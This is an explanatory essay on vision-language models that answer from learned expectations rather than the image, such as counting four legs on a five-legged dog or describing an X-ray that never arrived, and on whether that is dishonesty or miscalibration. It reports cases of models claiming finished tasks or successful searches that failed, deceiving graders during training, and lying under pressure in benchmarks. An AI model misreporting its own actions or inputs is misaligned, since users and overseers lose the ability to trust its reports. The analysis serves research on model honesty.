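# When learned priors override evidence, and what that implies for model honesty

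## How an expectation can outweigh an input

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most of its answers about photographs, charts, medical scans and screenshots fit the pictures, but some of the wrong ones are what a person would have guessed without looking. The model has learned what pictures of a certain kind usually contain, and it answers from that expectation although the picture shows something else or no picture arrived. One could call such an answer dishonest, overconfident or simply mistaken, and each description suggests a different remedy.

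A user shows a model a clear picture of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs it has. The model answers four. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures like this by having an image generator add a leg to side views of familiar animals, then kept only those in which the extra leg was easy to see. These are counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed so that the expected answer differs from what the image shows. Newer models still make mistakes on them. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that sixteen models were right on only about half of such images.

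In the other case, a user asks a model to interpret a chest X-ray, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question. It describes the X-ray anyway and names a finding. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) warn of this silent failure in *Mirage*, and they could provoke it in every leading model they tested. An answer that describes an image, file or tool result the model never received is a missing-input answer.

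### The dog in odds

Probability theory has a standard account of how an expectation and an observation combine. A prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines it, is the set of credences (degrees of belief) that someone has before acquiring a new piece of evidence. For a model looking at a dog, the evidence is whatever its visual processing extracts from the picture, which one can call the visual reading. The posterior is the degree of belief that results once the evidence has come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out the rule that connects them, and for two rival hypotheses it takes a simple form:

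posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true than if its rival were.

Suppose that before the picture arrives, four legs are 10,000 times more likely than five, and that the visual reading favours five by 100 to 1. Multiplying the odds for five gives 1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100, so four is still more likely, by 100 to 1. If the reading instead favours five by 1,000,000 to 1, the product is 100, and five is more likely by 100 to 1. The two are equally likely when the reading favours five by exactly 10,000 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any others.

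The first result may look perverse, but counting pictures helps explain it. Suppose a set has 10,000 pictures of four-legged dogs and one of a five-legged dog. A likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 could mean that a reasoner always sees five legs on the five-legged dog, and also sees five on one in a hundred of the others because it mistakes a tail or a shadow for a leg. It would then see five legs in 101 pictures, and in 100 of those the dog would have four. A reasoner with eyesight that poor should answer "four" even when it sees five, and this is still good reasoning when the picture happens to show the five-legged dog and the answer is wrong.

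A prior override is an answer that follows the prior even though the input shows something else, or shows nothing. The arithmetic implies that an override doesn't prove the reasoning was bad, and that the answer "four" could have several causes. The visual reading may have been weak even though the picture was clear. The model may have had a strong reading but given its expectation too much weight. Or the prior and the reading together may have favoured five, and some later step produced "four" anyway. A user can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone, and much of the dispute over honesty depends on which of them actually happens.

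### What is true of dogs and what this picture shows

In the dog case, a model could be answering how many legs the picture shows or how many legs dogs usually have. For nearly every photograph of a dog, the two answers are the same. A test made of ordinary photographs therefore cannot distinguish a model that counts from one that recalls, as Alzahrani and colleagues point out, and presumably neither can training on ordinary photographs. Telling them apart requires a picture of a dog with an unusual number of legs.

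The same split occurs in text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when a document says Google was founded in 2001. The model's answer is the correct year, but it isn't what the document says. That is an error if the user asked for a summary of the document, but not if they wanted to check the date. This defence is weaker in the dog example, because a person who points at a picture and asks how many legs "this animal" has wants to know about the animal in the picture.

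*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes facts that the image supports, facts that the prompt's text supplies, and prior knowledge in the model's parameters (the numerical weights set by training). It formally defines a conflict between two of these sources as a set of incompatible pairs of facts. "Dogs have four legs" and "this dog has five" are compatible, since the general statement allows exceptions. A conflict arises only when the model infers from the generalisation that this particular dog has four legs.

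That step also affects how strong the prior ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that, in diagnosing a patient, it makes sense to consider how common each disorder is in the most relevant sub-population to which the patient belongs. For the dog, the relevant population is arguably pictures of dogs that people ask leg-counting questions about, and altered pictures must be far more common there than five-legged dogs are in the street. If four legs were only 10 times likelier than five in that population, the weak reading of 100 to 1 would make five the better answer, by 10 to 1. So a prior that is entirely correct about the world can still be the wrong one to use for a particular question. It is hard to say how far a model should adjust for this, because nobody knows the true proportions, and they differ between a veterinary clinic and a test of AI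 systems.

### Contradicted, silent and missing inputs

In the five-legged dog example, the picture settles the question and the model's answer contradicts it. Expectation plays a different role when the picture leaves the question open. If an ordinary dog stands in long grass that hides its legs, the visible pixels are about equally probable whether it has four legs or five, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the posterior is close to the prior. "Four" is the sensible answer. Much useful interpretation works this way. If a vine covers the third letter of a red octagonal sign, a model that reads "STOP" has filled the gap correctly. Filling gaps becomes a problem when the model presents what it inferred as something the picture shows.

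Object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image it was given, can either contradict the input or go beyond it. A model that adds a fork to a fully visible table contradicts its input. If the frame cuts off half the table, the fork might be there, and the model has guessed about what lies outside the picture. For text, the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) similarly distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add material that nobody can verify against it.

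The failed X-ray fits neither description, because there is no source to contradict or check against. The prior decides the diagnosis just as it did the hidden legs, because with no image the evidence favours neither pneumonia nor clear lungs. But the dog in the grass exists and has legs, whereas the diagnosis also assumes an image that isn't there. Asadi and colleagues say that an ordinary hallucination fills in details within a valid "epistemic frame", while a missing-input answer constructs a false one, and everything later in the conversation then rests on it.

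A model may assume that an X-ray is attached when the input contains no image, even though the evidence could hardly be clearer. Questions worded as if a picture were attached nearly always come with one, and training may never penalise a model for assuming so. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) similarly argues that the training objective never supervises the response to an invalid input, and that the model then answers as if it had imputed the image from the question. The paper's examples, which are similar to a failed upload, include a blank image and a genuine scan of the right kind that is not the one the question is about. The wrong scan is harder to classify because it contains plenty of evidence, all of it about another patient.

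### How the models are built and where the priors come from

Most current vision-language models share a basic design. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, often a small network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches and the user's question as a single sequence and writes the answer piece by piece, each time assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual convergence on this design, with a language model that has already been trained extensively. The language model can be far larger than the other components. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters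 to a language model of 743 billion, through a projector of 50 million. Their design is extreme, and it leaves the language model exactly as it was after text training; developers more commonly train the encoder and language model together on images and text. Parameter counts are a poor guide to influence, but the language model has usually learned a great deal from text before it receives any pictures.

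That learning includes how things look. Language models pick up from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, and Vo and colleagues suggest that vision-language models inherit strong expectations from this source. People write about four-legged dogs and almost never about five-legged ones. Pictures reinforce the same expectations, since nearly all the dogs in training photographs have four legs too. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) call what language models acquire from text "visual priors", though they use the term for implicit knowledge and latent abilities in general, and explicitly not for a Bayesian probability distribution. They describe these priors as mostly a benefit, because they let a language model take up visual tasks after relatively little training on images.

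In this design, a single computation combines the image and the expectation. No component holds the prior or the likelihood ratio, and nothing multiplies them, so the odds calculation describes how the two influences balance in the answer, not the mechanism that produces it. Researchers can still probe the prior by asking the same question without the image. Lee and colleagues call the language model "the prior" when it answers this way. The failed upload creates the same condition by accident, because the image patches are missing from the sequence but the decoder can still continue from the question alone.

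A model's expectation does not always outweigh an image. A language model will normally complete "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon", but *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that a suitable image can make "sun" the more likely word.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

An answer is accurate when it matches the facts, so the accurate answer for the picture of the dog is five. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that what such a system predicts with 95% confidence should happen about 95% of the time. Honesty, in the simplest definition, is saying what one believes to be true.

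Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate honesty from truthfulness, which requires a statement to be true whatever the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make nearly the same distinction but apply "accuracy" to a model's beliefs rather than its answers. Under both definitions, a model can be honest but wrong, or right about the facts but dishonest in reporting them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable, even for an agent with limited knowledge. These distinctions assume that a model has something worth calling a belief, and in the dog example it is far from obvious whether that belief would be "four" or "five".

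Whether a model is well calibrated depends on the mix of cases it is tested on. Suppose a model answers "four legs, 99% sure" to every picture of a dog. On a set of 9,900 ordinary pictures and 100 altered ones, it would be right 99% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set without using any of the pictures, and confidently wrong on every altered one. A single confidence figure also doesn't show what the model is unsure about. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) observe in *VL-Calibration* that a wrong answer about an image may come from misperceiving it or from reasoning badly about a correct perception, and they propose that models state separate confidences for perception and reasoning.

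These terms allow three verdicts on the dog and the X-ray. The first is that the answers are dishonest, because the model's internal activity represents the correct count, or the fact that no X-ray arrived, but the answer conveys something else. The second is that the model is miscalibrated, meaning that it gives its expectations too much weight or states the result with more confidence than its record supports. A model can do this without being insincere. The third is that the answers are honest mistakes, like those of a proofreader who misses a misprint in a familiar word.

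The verdicts can overlap. An honest mistake can also be badly calibrated, and usually is if the speaker sounds certain. A single answer may also convey several things. "The X-ray shows a shadow on the left lung" reports a finding and implies that the speaker has looked at the X-ray. A model could conceivably be sincere about the shadow but not about having looked at the X-ray.

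## The view that such answers are dishonest

Those who call such answers dishonest mainly object that the answers imply the model has looked. OpenAI has built a version of this objection into its safety testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-5 models, defines deception as a response to the user that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The document has a separate section on hallucination, but OpenAI put questions about missing images under deception.

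### Why a missing image counts as deception

OpenAI doesn't explain this choice, and its wording is inconsistent, since the same document says earlier models would "hallucinate" answers about absent images. Its method of measuring hallucination suggests a reason, though. OpenAI had a grading model with web access look for factual errors in responses, which doesn't help much when a response describes an X-ray that never arrived. The diagnosis may be true, since the patient may really have pneumonia, and there is no image to check the description against. But the model certainly didn't examine an X-ray, so implying that it did is a false claim about its own action, which the definition of deception covers.

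The other failures that OpenAI groups under deception are similar. In one, a model's browsing tool returns only error codes, and the model answers as if the search had worked. In another, a coding agent can't finish a task because it has no network access, but reports that it has finished. In each case the user is left with a false belief about what happened after the request. OpenAI also used the same remedy for all of them, giving the model tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't.

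OpenAI suggests that models can learn deception during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores their answers. An answer that tricks the grader earns a high reward even if the model's reasoning was uncertain. A grader that can't tell whether the model received a chart might therefore reward a fluent description of a missing one. OpenAI offers this as a possible source of deception in general, not as a finding about absent images.

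The definition applies less clearly to the five-legged dog. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model notes five legs in its reasoning, decides that dogs have four, and replies "I can see four legs", the reply misrepresents that reasoning. If it writes only "a dog, so four legs" and replies "four", the reply is wrong about the picture but arguably faithful to the reasoning. When a model writes no reasoning, there is nothing readable to compare its answer with, and OpenAI concedes that deception is much harder to study in such models.

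### The argument in premises

OpenAI's classification suggests a more general argument, which has three premises:

1. Anyone who answers a question about a picture gives the listener to understand that the answer comes from looking at it.
2. The model's answer did not come from looking.
3. The listener relies on the difference.

The answer therefore misleads the listener about something that matters to them. Calling it dishonest requires the further assumption that a speaker can be dishonest about the source of a true statement.

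That assumption has some support in ordinary cases of lying. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) considers a man who lies about having twenty dollars in his pocket. The man says nothing about his own beliefs, but he gives the listener reason to think he believes the money is there. He therefore misrepresents what he believes as well as what is in his pocket. Similarly, a speaker can imply having looked at the X-ray without saying so. An answer's implied source is what it conveys about how the speaker reached it.

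A numerical example illustrates the premise about reliance. Suppose a doctor puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4 and would give a positive X-ray reading a likelihood ratio of 10. A report of pneumonia then raises the odds to 10 to 4, and the probability from 20% to about 71%. If the model wrote the report without an X-ray, at best it combined general medical knowledge with the symptoms the doctor typed into the question. That may be useful as a second opinion, but the doctor has counted it as evidence from an X-ray. The person asking about the dog likewise relies on the answer being based on evidence about that particular dog.

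In the dog case, the weakest premise is that the model answered without looking. The picture's patches entered the computation that produced "four", and if the model can also say that the dog is brown and standing on grass, it has clearly used some of them. A weak visual reading overridden by a strong expectation still counts as looking, much as a hurried glance does. A narrower version of the premise may be true, namely that the number in the answer did not depend on the legs in the picture, but this has to be tested for the particular model and picture.

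In the scan case, nobody can dispute that premise, because there was nothing to look at. The weaker claim is that the answer conveys that the model looked. "The X-ray shows a shadow on the left lung" plainly conveys this. But a model that answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B may only be guessing, as a student might when a figure failed to print, and exams usually allow guessing. "This is most consistent with pneumonia" is harder to classify, because a reader could take it as an interpretation of the image or as a judgement about the symptoms.

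### Indifference to truth

A critic could accept that the model processed the picture of the dog and still object that concern for accuracy played no part in producing the answer. This is the charge of bullshit, in Frankfurt's philosophical sense of the word.

Frankfurt works from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurd but asks what the complaint could have been. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying, but her description was much more specific than anything she knew, and she offered it without caring whether it was correct. Frankfurt distinguishes this from a careless mistake, because in Wittgenstein's eyes she was "not even trying" to get it right.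 A report that places a shadow in a particular part of a lung, when no X-ray arrived, is too specific in the same way.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Fisher sets out their definitions in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). Bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" otherwise.

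Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They argue that if it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. If it does, its design directs those intentions toward producing convincing text, and true sentences appear only because they are often the likely ones. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes a similar case for general readers, arguing that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

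Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more tentative about hard bullshit. The idea comes from a passage by Frankfurt, reproduced in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log blog post about their paper. Frankfurt says a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but does try to deceive them about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that training shaped ChatGPT to talk like a person. If that function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, and its output is hard bullshit.

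The description of the missing X-ray fits the soft definition well, because it claims to be about the patient's X-ray but no feature of that X-ray could have changed it. The model may still favour common findings over rare ones, so it isn't indifferent to what is likely for patients of this kind.

The answer "four" also counts as soft bullshit under their definition, but so does everything else a language model writes, including "five," the correct answer for the dog. A more discriminating test would be whether the answer changes when the picture does. A model that answers "four" whatever the picture shows fails that test. But the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested got about half of the altered pictures right, so "indifferent" seems the wrong word for them.

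The answer about the scan partly fits the definition of hard bullshit. "The X-ray shows" misrepresents what the model is doing, because the reader thinks that it is interpreting an image when it is composing a plausible report. But the intention to mislead is still missing, and the function that Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose, passing for a person, doesn't supply it. The model would have that function just as much when it read a real X-ray correctly. OpenAI's account of training suggests a function that fits better. If graders rewarded answers that only looked as if the model had done the work, training selected for that appearance. In the dog example, answering only "four" hardly misrepresents what the model is doing, although "I counted the legs and there are four" would if the model had not counted.

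### Replies to the charge of bullshit

Fisher thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but doubts that Frankfurt's definition transfers so easily. A mindless system can't be indifferent if indifference is a state of mind. If indifference is only the lack of an attitude, a system with no intentions still may not be saying anything, just as the wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

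Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention minds. "Mindless bullshitting" is issuing propositional content (something that can be true or false) in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether it is true. A system that has some procedure for checking isn't bullshitting, even if the procedure is poor and the answer is false, just as a person who sincerely relies on poor evidence isn't.

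By this standard the description of the X-ray is mindless bullshitting, because the model wrote findings it had nothing to check against. The verdict on the answer about the dog depends on whether processing a picture counts as assessing an answer about it. Fisher was writing about text, but if checking an answer poorly still counts as assessing it, looking poorly at the picture presumably does too. A model that zooms in on the legs, miscounts them and says "four" is certainly not bullshitting in this sense.

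David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object to the account given by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They would judge a model's output by its own flaws, such as falsity or shallowness, rather than by the model's indifference to truth. Wyatt, in *Output first*, gives their three reasons. Developers now tune many models for correctness, so calling those models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading. The comparison with a human bullshitter also assumes a capacity for concern that models may not have. And the definition counts a useful critique of a draft as bullshit, along with a list of invented articles. Wyatt develops their approach into a definition on which an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

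Both running cases count as bullshit under Wyatt's definition, since neither answer helps the person who asked. But so does the report of a radiologist who studies a film for an hour and honestly misreads it. Wyatt's definition makes "bullshit" more selective by separating it from honesty, so it can't support the view that these answers are dishonest. It also excludes a model's answer of "four" for an ordinary dog, given without using the picture, because that answer is correct and may be useful. Under Frankfurt's account, that answer would still be bullshit.

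Some critics reject the comparison altogether. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their errors. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, finds that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and turns to philosophical theories of what artefacts are for. The step from "designed to sound human" to "indifferent to truth" is open to challenge because it depends on what one takes a model's function to be. Developers who reward models for correct answers and for admitting failure have arguably given them a function beyond sounding human.

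### Negligence

A speaker can care about the truth and still be at fault for not finding it. *Bullshit Advertising*, an essay on the ethics of advertising, argues that Frankfurt's definition of bullshit leaves such people out. A student who wants a good grade knows that what she writes has to be true or at least plausible, so she is not indifferent to truth. Teachers still call her muddled essay bullshit if she could have done better by working harder, but they take the word back if they learn it was the best she could do. The essay calls this kind of bullshit "culpably confused".

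The same reasoning applies to reports about pictures. Suppose a building inspector certifies a roof without climbing up to it, because roofs of that age are nearly always sound. He believes what he writes and may well be right, but he is answerable for the report because he could have looked and did not. The owner might also call him dishonest, since an inspector's certificate implies an inspection. If he had written "not inspected, but probably sound", he would have been honest, though the owner might still complain that he had not done the inspection. Negligence therefore makes a report dishonest only if the report implies that its author looked.

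Whether the charge applies to a model depends largely on what "could have looked" means. In the dog case, the model had the image. If it answers "five" when the user tells it to go through the legs one by one, it had the ability to count them and didn't use it. If no instruction gets it to five, it resembles the student who did her best, and the charge no longer applies. In the scan case there was no X-ray to look at, but the model might have noticed that it was missing. Training can evidently improve this, since OpenAI recorded deceptive answers to 9% of missing-image questions for gpt-5-thinking, against 87% for its older model o3. That doesn't show that o3, as trained, could have done better. It may be the developers who could have done better, since they decide what a model learns to check. But a developer can be negligent without the model's answer being dishonest, just as a badly trained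 clerk can pass on false information in good faith.

### The objection that nobody intended to deceive

On the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe is false and wants the listener to believe it. A model that describes an X-ray it was never given may meet neither condition, and many people would conclude that it can't be dishonest.

People who call such answers dishonest can accept that the model is not lying, because their accounts don't require an intention to deceive. OpenAI's definition compares a response with the reasoning and actions behind it, whatever the purpose. Soft bullshit is by definition produced without an intention to mislead, and Fisher's version doesn't even require a mind. Negligence is usually unintentional.

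The charge is easier to prove if it doesn't require intention, but "dishonest" then becomes a less obvious word for it. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misrepresents the tank, and drivers rely on it, but nobody calls it dishonest. The defenders' best answer is that a model, unlike a gauge, can also report where its answers come from. It can write "no image came through", and some models now usually do. When it writes "the X-ray shows" instead, it misdescribes its own work as well as making an unsupported claim about the patient, and the user can't tell this from the wording. Someone who thinks honesty is only a matter of saying what one believes can accept all this and still call the answer misleading rather than dishonest.

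## The view that such answers are miscalibrated

One could compare the answer "four" to a forecast of sun on a day when it rains. The forecaster hasn't lied, and one wet day doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Similarly, the model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and any fault lies in that probability. On this view, calling the answer dishonest misdescribes the problem, and developers should correct the model's probabilities or the way it expresses them.

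### Honest but deluded

Evans and colleagues provide the vocabulary for this view. Besides honesty and truthfulness, they define being undeluded, which means believing only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, so any false statement involves a failure of honesty or a false belief. If the model says the dog in the picture has four legs because it believes so, it is being honest about a false belief.

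Evans and colleagues don't think this makes the answer acceptable. A rule that demanded only honesty would leave a loophole, because a system under pressure to say something false could satisfy the rule by coming to believe it. Training that rewarded both sincerity and confident reports on missing scans might produce a model that sincerely believes a scan is there. They therefore propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Whether a statement violates the standard depends on what information the system had, but not on why it made the statement. Answering "four" would presumably violate it if comparable models can see the fifth leg.

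### Why an override passes a test for lying

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance because an employer wants a favourable press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief contradicts the facts. If the neutral answers disagree, the model is treated as having no belief, so it cannot have lied.

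Among ten leading models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but also tended to lie more. The increase in lying is partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, and it weakens when Ren and colleagues exclude those cases. Even so, how much a model knows is a poor guide to how honest it is under pressure.

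A model whose prior overrides the evidence would pass this test. Suppose researchers show a model the five-legged dog and ask three times how many legs it has. The model says four each time, and when asked whether anything about the animal is unusual, it says no. Its belief and its answer are both "four", so the test counts it as honest but inaccurate. If it wavers between four and five, the test counts it as having no belief, and it still hasn't lied. To fail, it would have to say "five" when asked neutrally and "four" under pressure, and an ordinary question about legs applies no pressure. The model passes almost automatically because the same neutral question both produces the error and measures the belief. Passing shows that the answer is stable, but it doesn't rule out that some part of the model's internal activity favours five.

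One group of MASK examples complicates this, in which the developer's private instructions to the model contain the relevant facts. Ren and colleagues skip the belief questions for these examples because the model already has the facts. If a picture supplies facts in the same way, the fifth leg is already in the model's context and the answer "four" contradicts it. Skipping the questions is reasonable for a few lines of text, which a capable model is very unlikely to misread. But skipping them for a picture would assume that the model took in the fifth leg, which is the point in dispute.

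A model that describes an X-ray the user never attached also passes MASK if the proposition is about the lung and the model reports the same shadow every time. It could fail if the proposition were "the user attached an X-ray". A model that denies this when asked neutrally, but writes "the X-ray shows a shadow" when asked for a diagnosis, has contradicted itself. But MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, and the diagnosis merely implies that the user attached an X-ray, so the result would depend on how strictly one reads the sentence.

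In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) separate lies from errors by looking inside a model. They define the probability of hallucination as the chance of a false answer to a plain question, and the probability of lying as the chance of one when the model has an incentive or an instruction to lie. In one experiment, they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lie when asked questions it normally answers correctly more than 90% of the time. When they disabled 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, the rate of false answers fell to the model's ordinary hallucination rate.

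Lying on instruction therefore seems to depend on mechanisms that aren't required for this model's ordinary errors. This is a reason to treat the two separately, although an instruction to lie is an unusually clear case. The answer "four" is a hallucination by these definitions, because nobody gave the model a reason to lie about the dog. But the definitions also count every other wrong answer to a plain question as a hallucination, even if the model's internal activity contradicted it.

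### How grading rewards guessing

If "pneumonia" is only the model's best guess, the model could say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two stages why models often don't.

The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Similarly, if a scan never arrived, a model cannot determine its contents from anything it has learned or received.

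The dog is more like another of their examples, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. Kalai and colleagues think the model was poorly suited to the task, partly because language models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning and reliably gets the right answer by spelling the word letter by letter. An image encoder likewise gives the language model patches of the image instead of separate legs, so some answers of "four" may have a similar cause.

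Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. On a five-option question about a missing X-ray, even picking a letter at random earns a fifth of a point on average. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

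### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target, t, and a matching penalty. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt and simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore better only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) A target of zero carries no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

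Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that abstains whenever its confidence is below the stated target. Testers can check for this by varying the target, without asking the model for a probability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train this behaviour failed to make models act differently at different targets, and offers a method that does.

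The rule works well when the scan is missing, at least if the model's confidence reflects how little information it has. Suppose the symptoms in the question make pneumonia 40% likely. Under ordinary grading, answering "pneumonia" has an expected score of 0.4 points. With a target of 75%, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model should abstain.

The penalty helps less with the five-legged dog. A model that is 99% confident in "four" has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points at a target of 90%, so it answers, and it loses 9 points whenever the dog has five legs. The penalty sets how confident a model must be to answer, but that confidence may still be wrong for the picture in question. Using the penalty in training would at least increase the benefit of examining the picture. On 990 ordinary dogs and 10 five-legged ones, always answering "four" averages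 0.99 points under ordinary grading and 0.90 at the 90% target. Counting correctly earns 1 point per picture under both, so the advantage of counting rises from 0.01 to 0.10. That is still small, and it disappears if the training set has no five-legged dogs.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on every unusual dog

The same thousand pictures cause trouble for the miscalibration view itself. Kalai and colleagues take their strictest definition of calibration from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. For a model that states its confidence, the condition is:

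P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c, for every c that the model uses

The model that answers "four, 99% sure" for every dog meets this condition, because it uses only one value of c and is right on exactly 99% of the thousand pictures. It is therefore calibrated, even though it gets every five-legged dog wrong.

The problem barely affects other common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For this model it is (990 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.99²)/1,000 = 0.0099, very close to the perfect score of zero. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. This shows why accuracy and calibration need to be measured separately, but the dog model would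 do well on both.

### Calibration within groups

Defenders of the view can reply that the model is badly calibrated on five-legged dogs, and that averaging over all dogs hides this. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed the underlying idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect people from unfair predictions. Suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A lender that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated over the community, but treats the reliable borrowers unfairly. Similarly, a model that is 99% sure about every dog can be calibrated over all dogs but far too confident about the five-legged ones.

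Their stronger requirement, multicalibration, applies to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Within each group, for each predicted probability v, the members who received that prediction must have an average true probability within a small tolerance of v. (The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group.) If the collection includes "ordinary dogs" and "five-legged dogs", the model fails because its 99% is close to the actual 100% on ordinary dogs but far from the actual 0% on five-legged ones.

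Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to learn a predictor that passes this test. Their algorithm finds a group on which the current predictions are off, shifts those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats until no group in the collection fails. They prove that this barely reduces overall accuracy, and that where it changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. This supports a more defensible version of the view, that a prior override is miscalibrated because the model treats an unusual group as if it were typical.

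However, the result depends on the choice of groups. If the only group is "pictures of dogs", the model that always answers "four" passes. If every possible group is included, each picture is also a group of its own. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, so "miscalibrated" would then mean little more than "wrong".

Their compromise is to protect groups that are large enough and that a reasonably simple computation can identify from the available data. By their bound, lowering the minimum group size from 10% of the population to 1%, the share of five-legged dogs here, multiplies the number of training examples needed by about 32.

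The requirement that the data identify the group is harder to apply to the dog, because picking out pictures of five-legged dogs takes much the same skill as answering the question. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a mayor who complains that a forecaster was too pessimistic about the days that turned out sunny. The complaint is unreasonable if nothing distinguished those days in advance. Similarly, if nothing the model extracts from the picture sets a five-legged dog apart, we can hardly fault the model for treating the dog as typical, though we could still fault its visual processing. If that processing does detect the fifth leg, the model had the information it needed to treat the picture differently. Even the charge of miscalibration therefore depends partly on what the model extracted from the picture.

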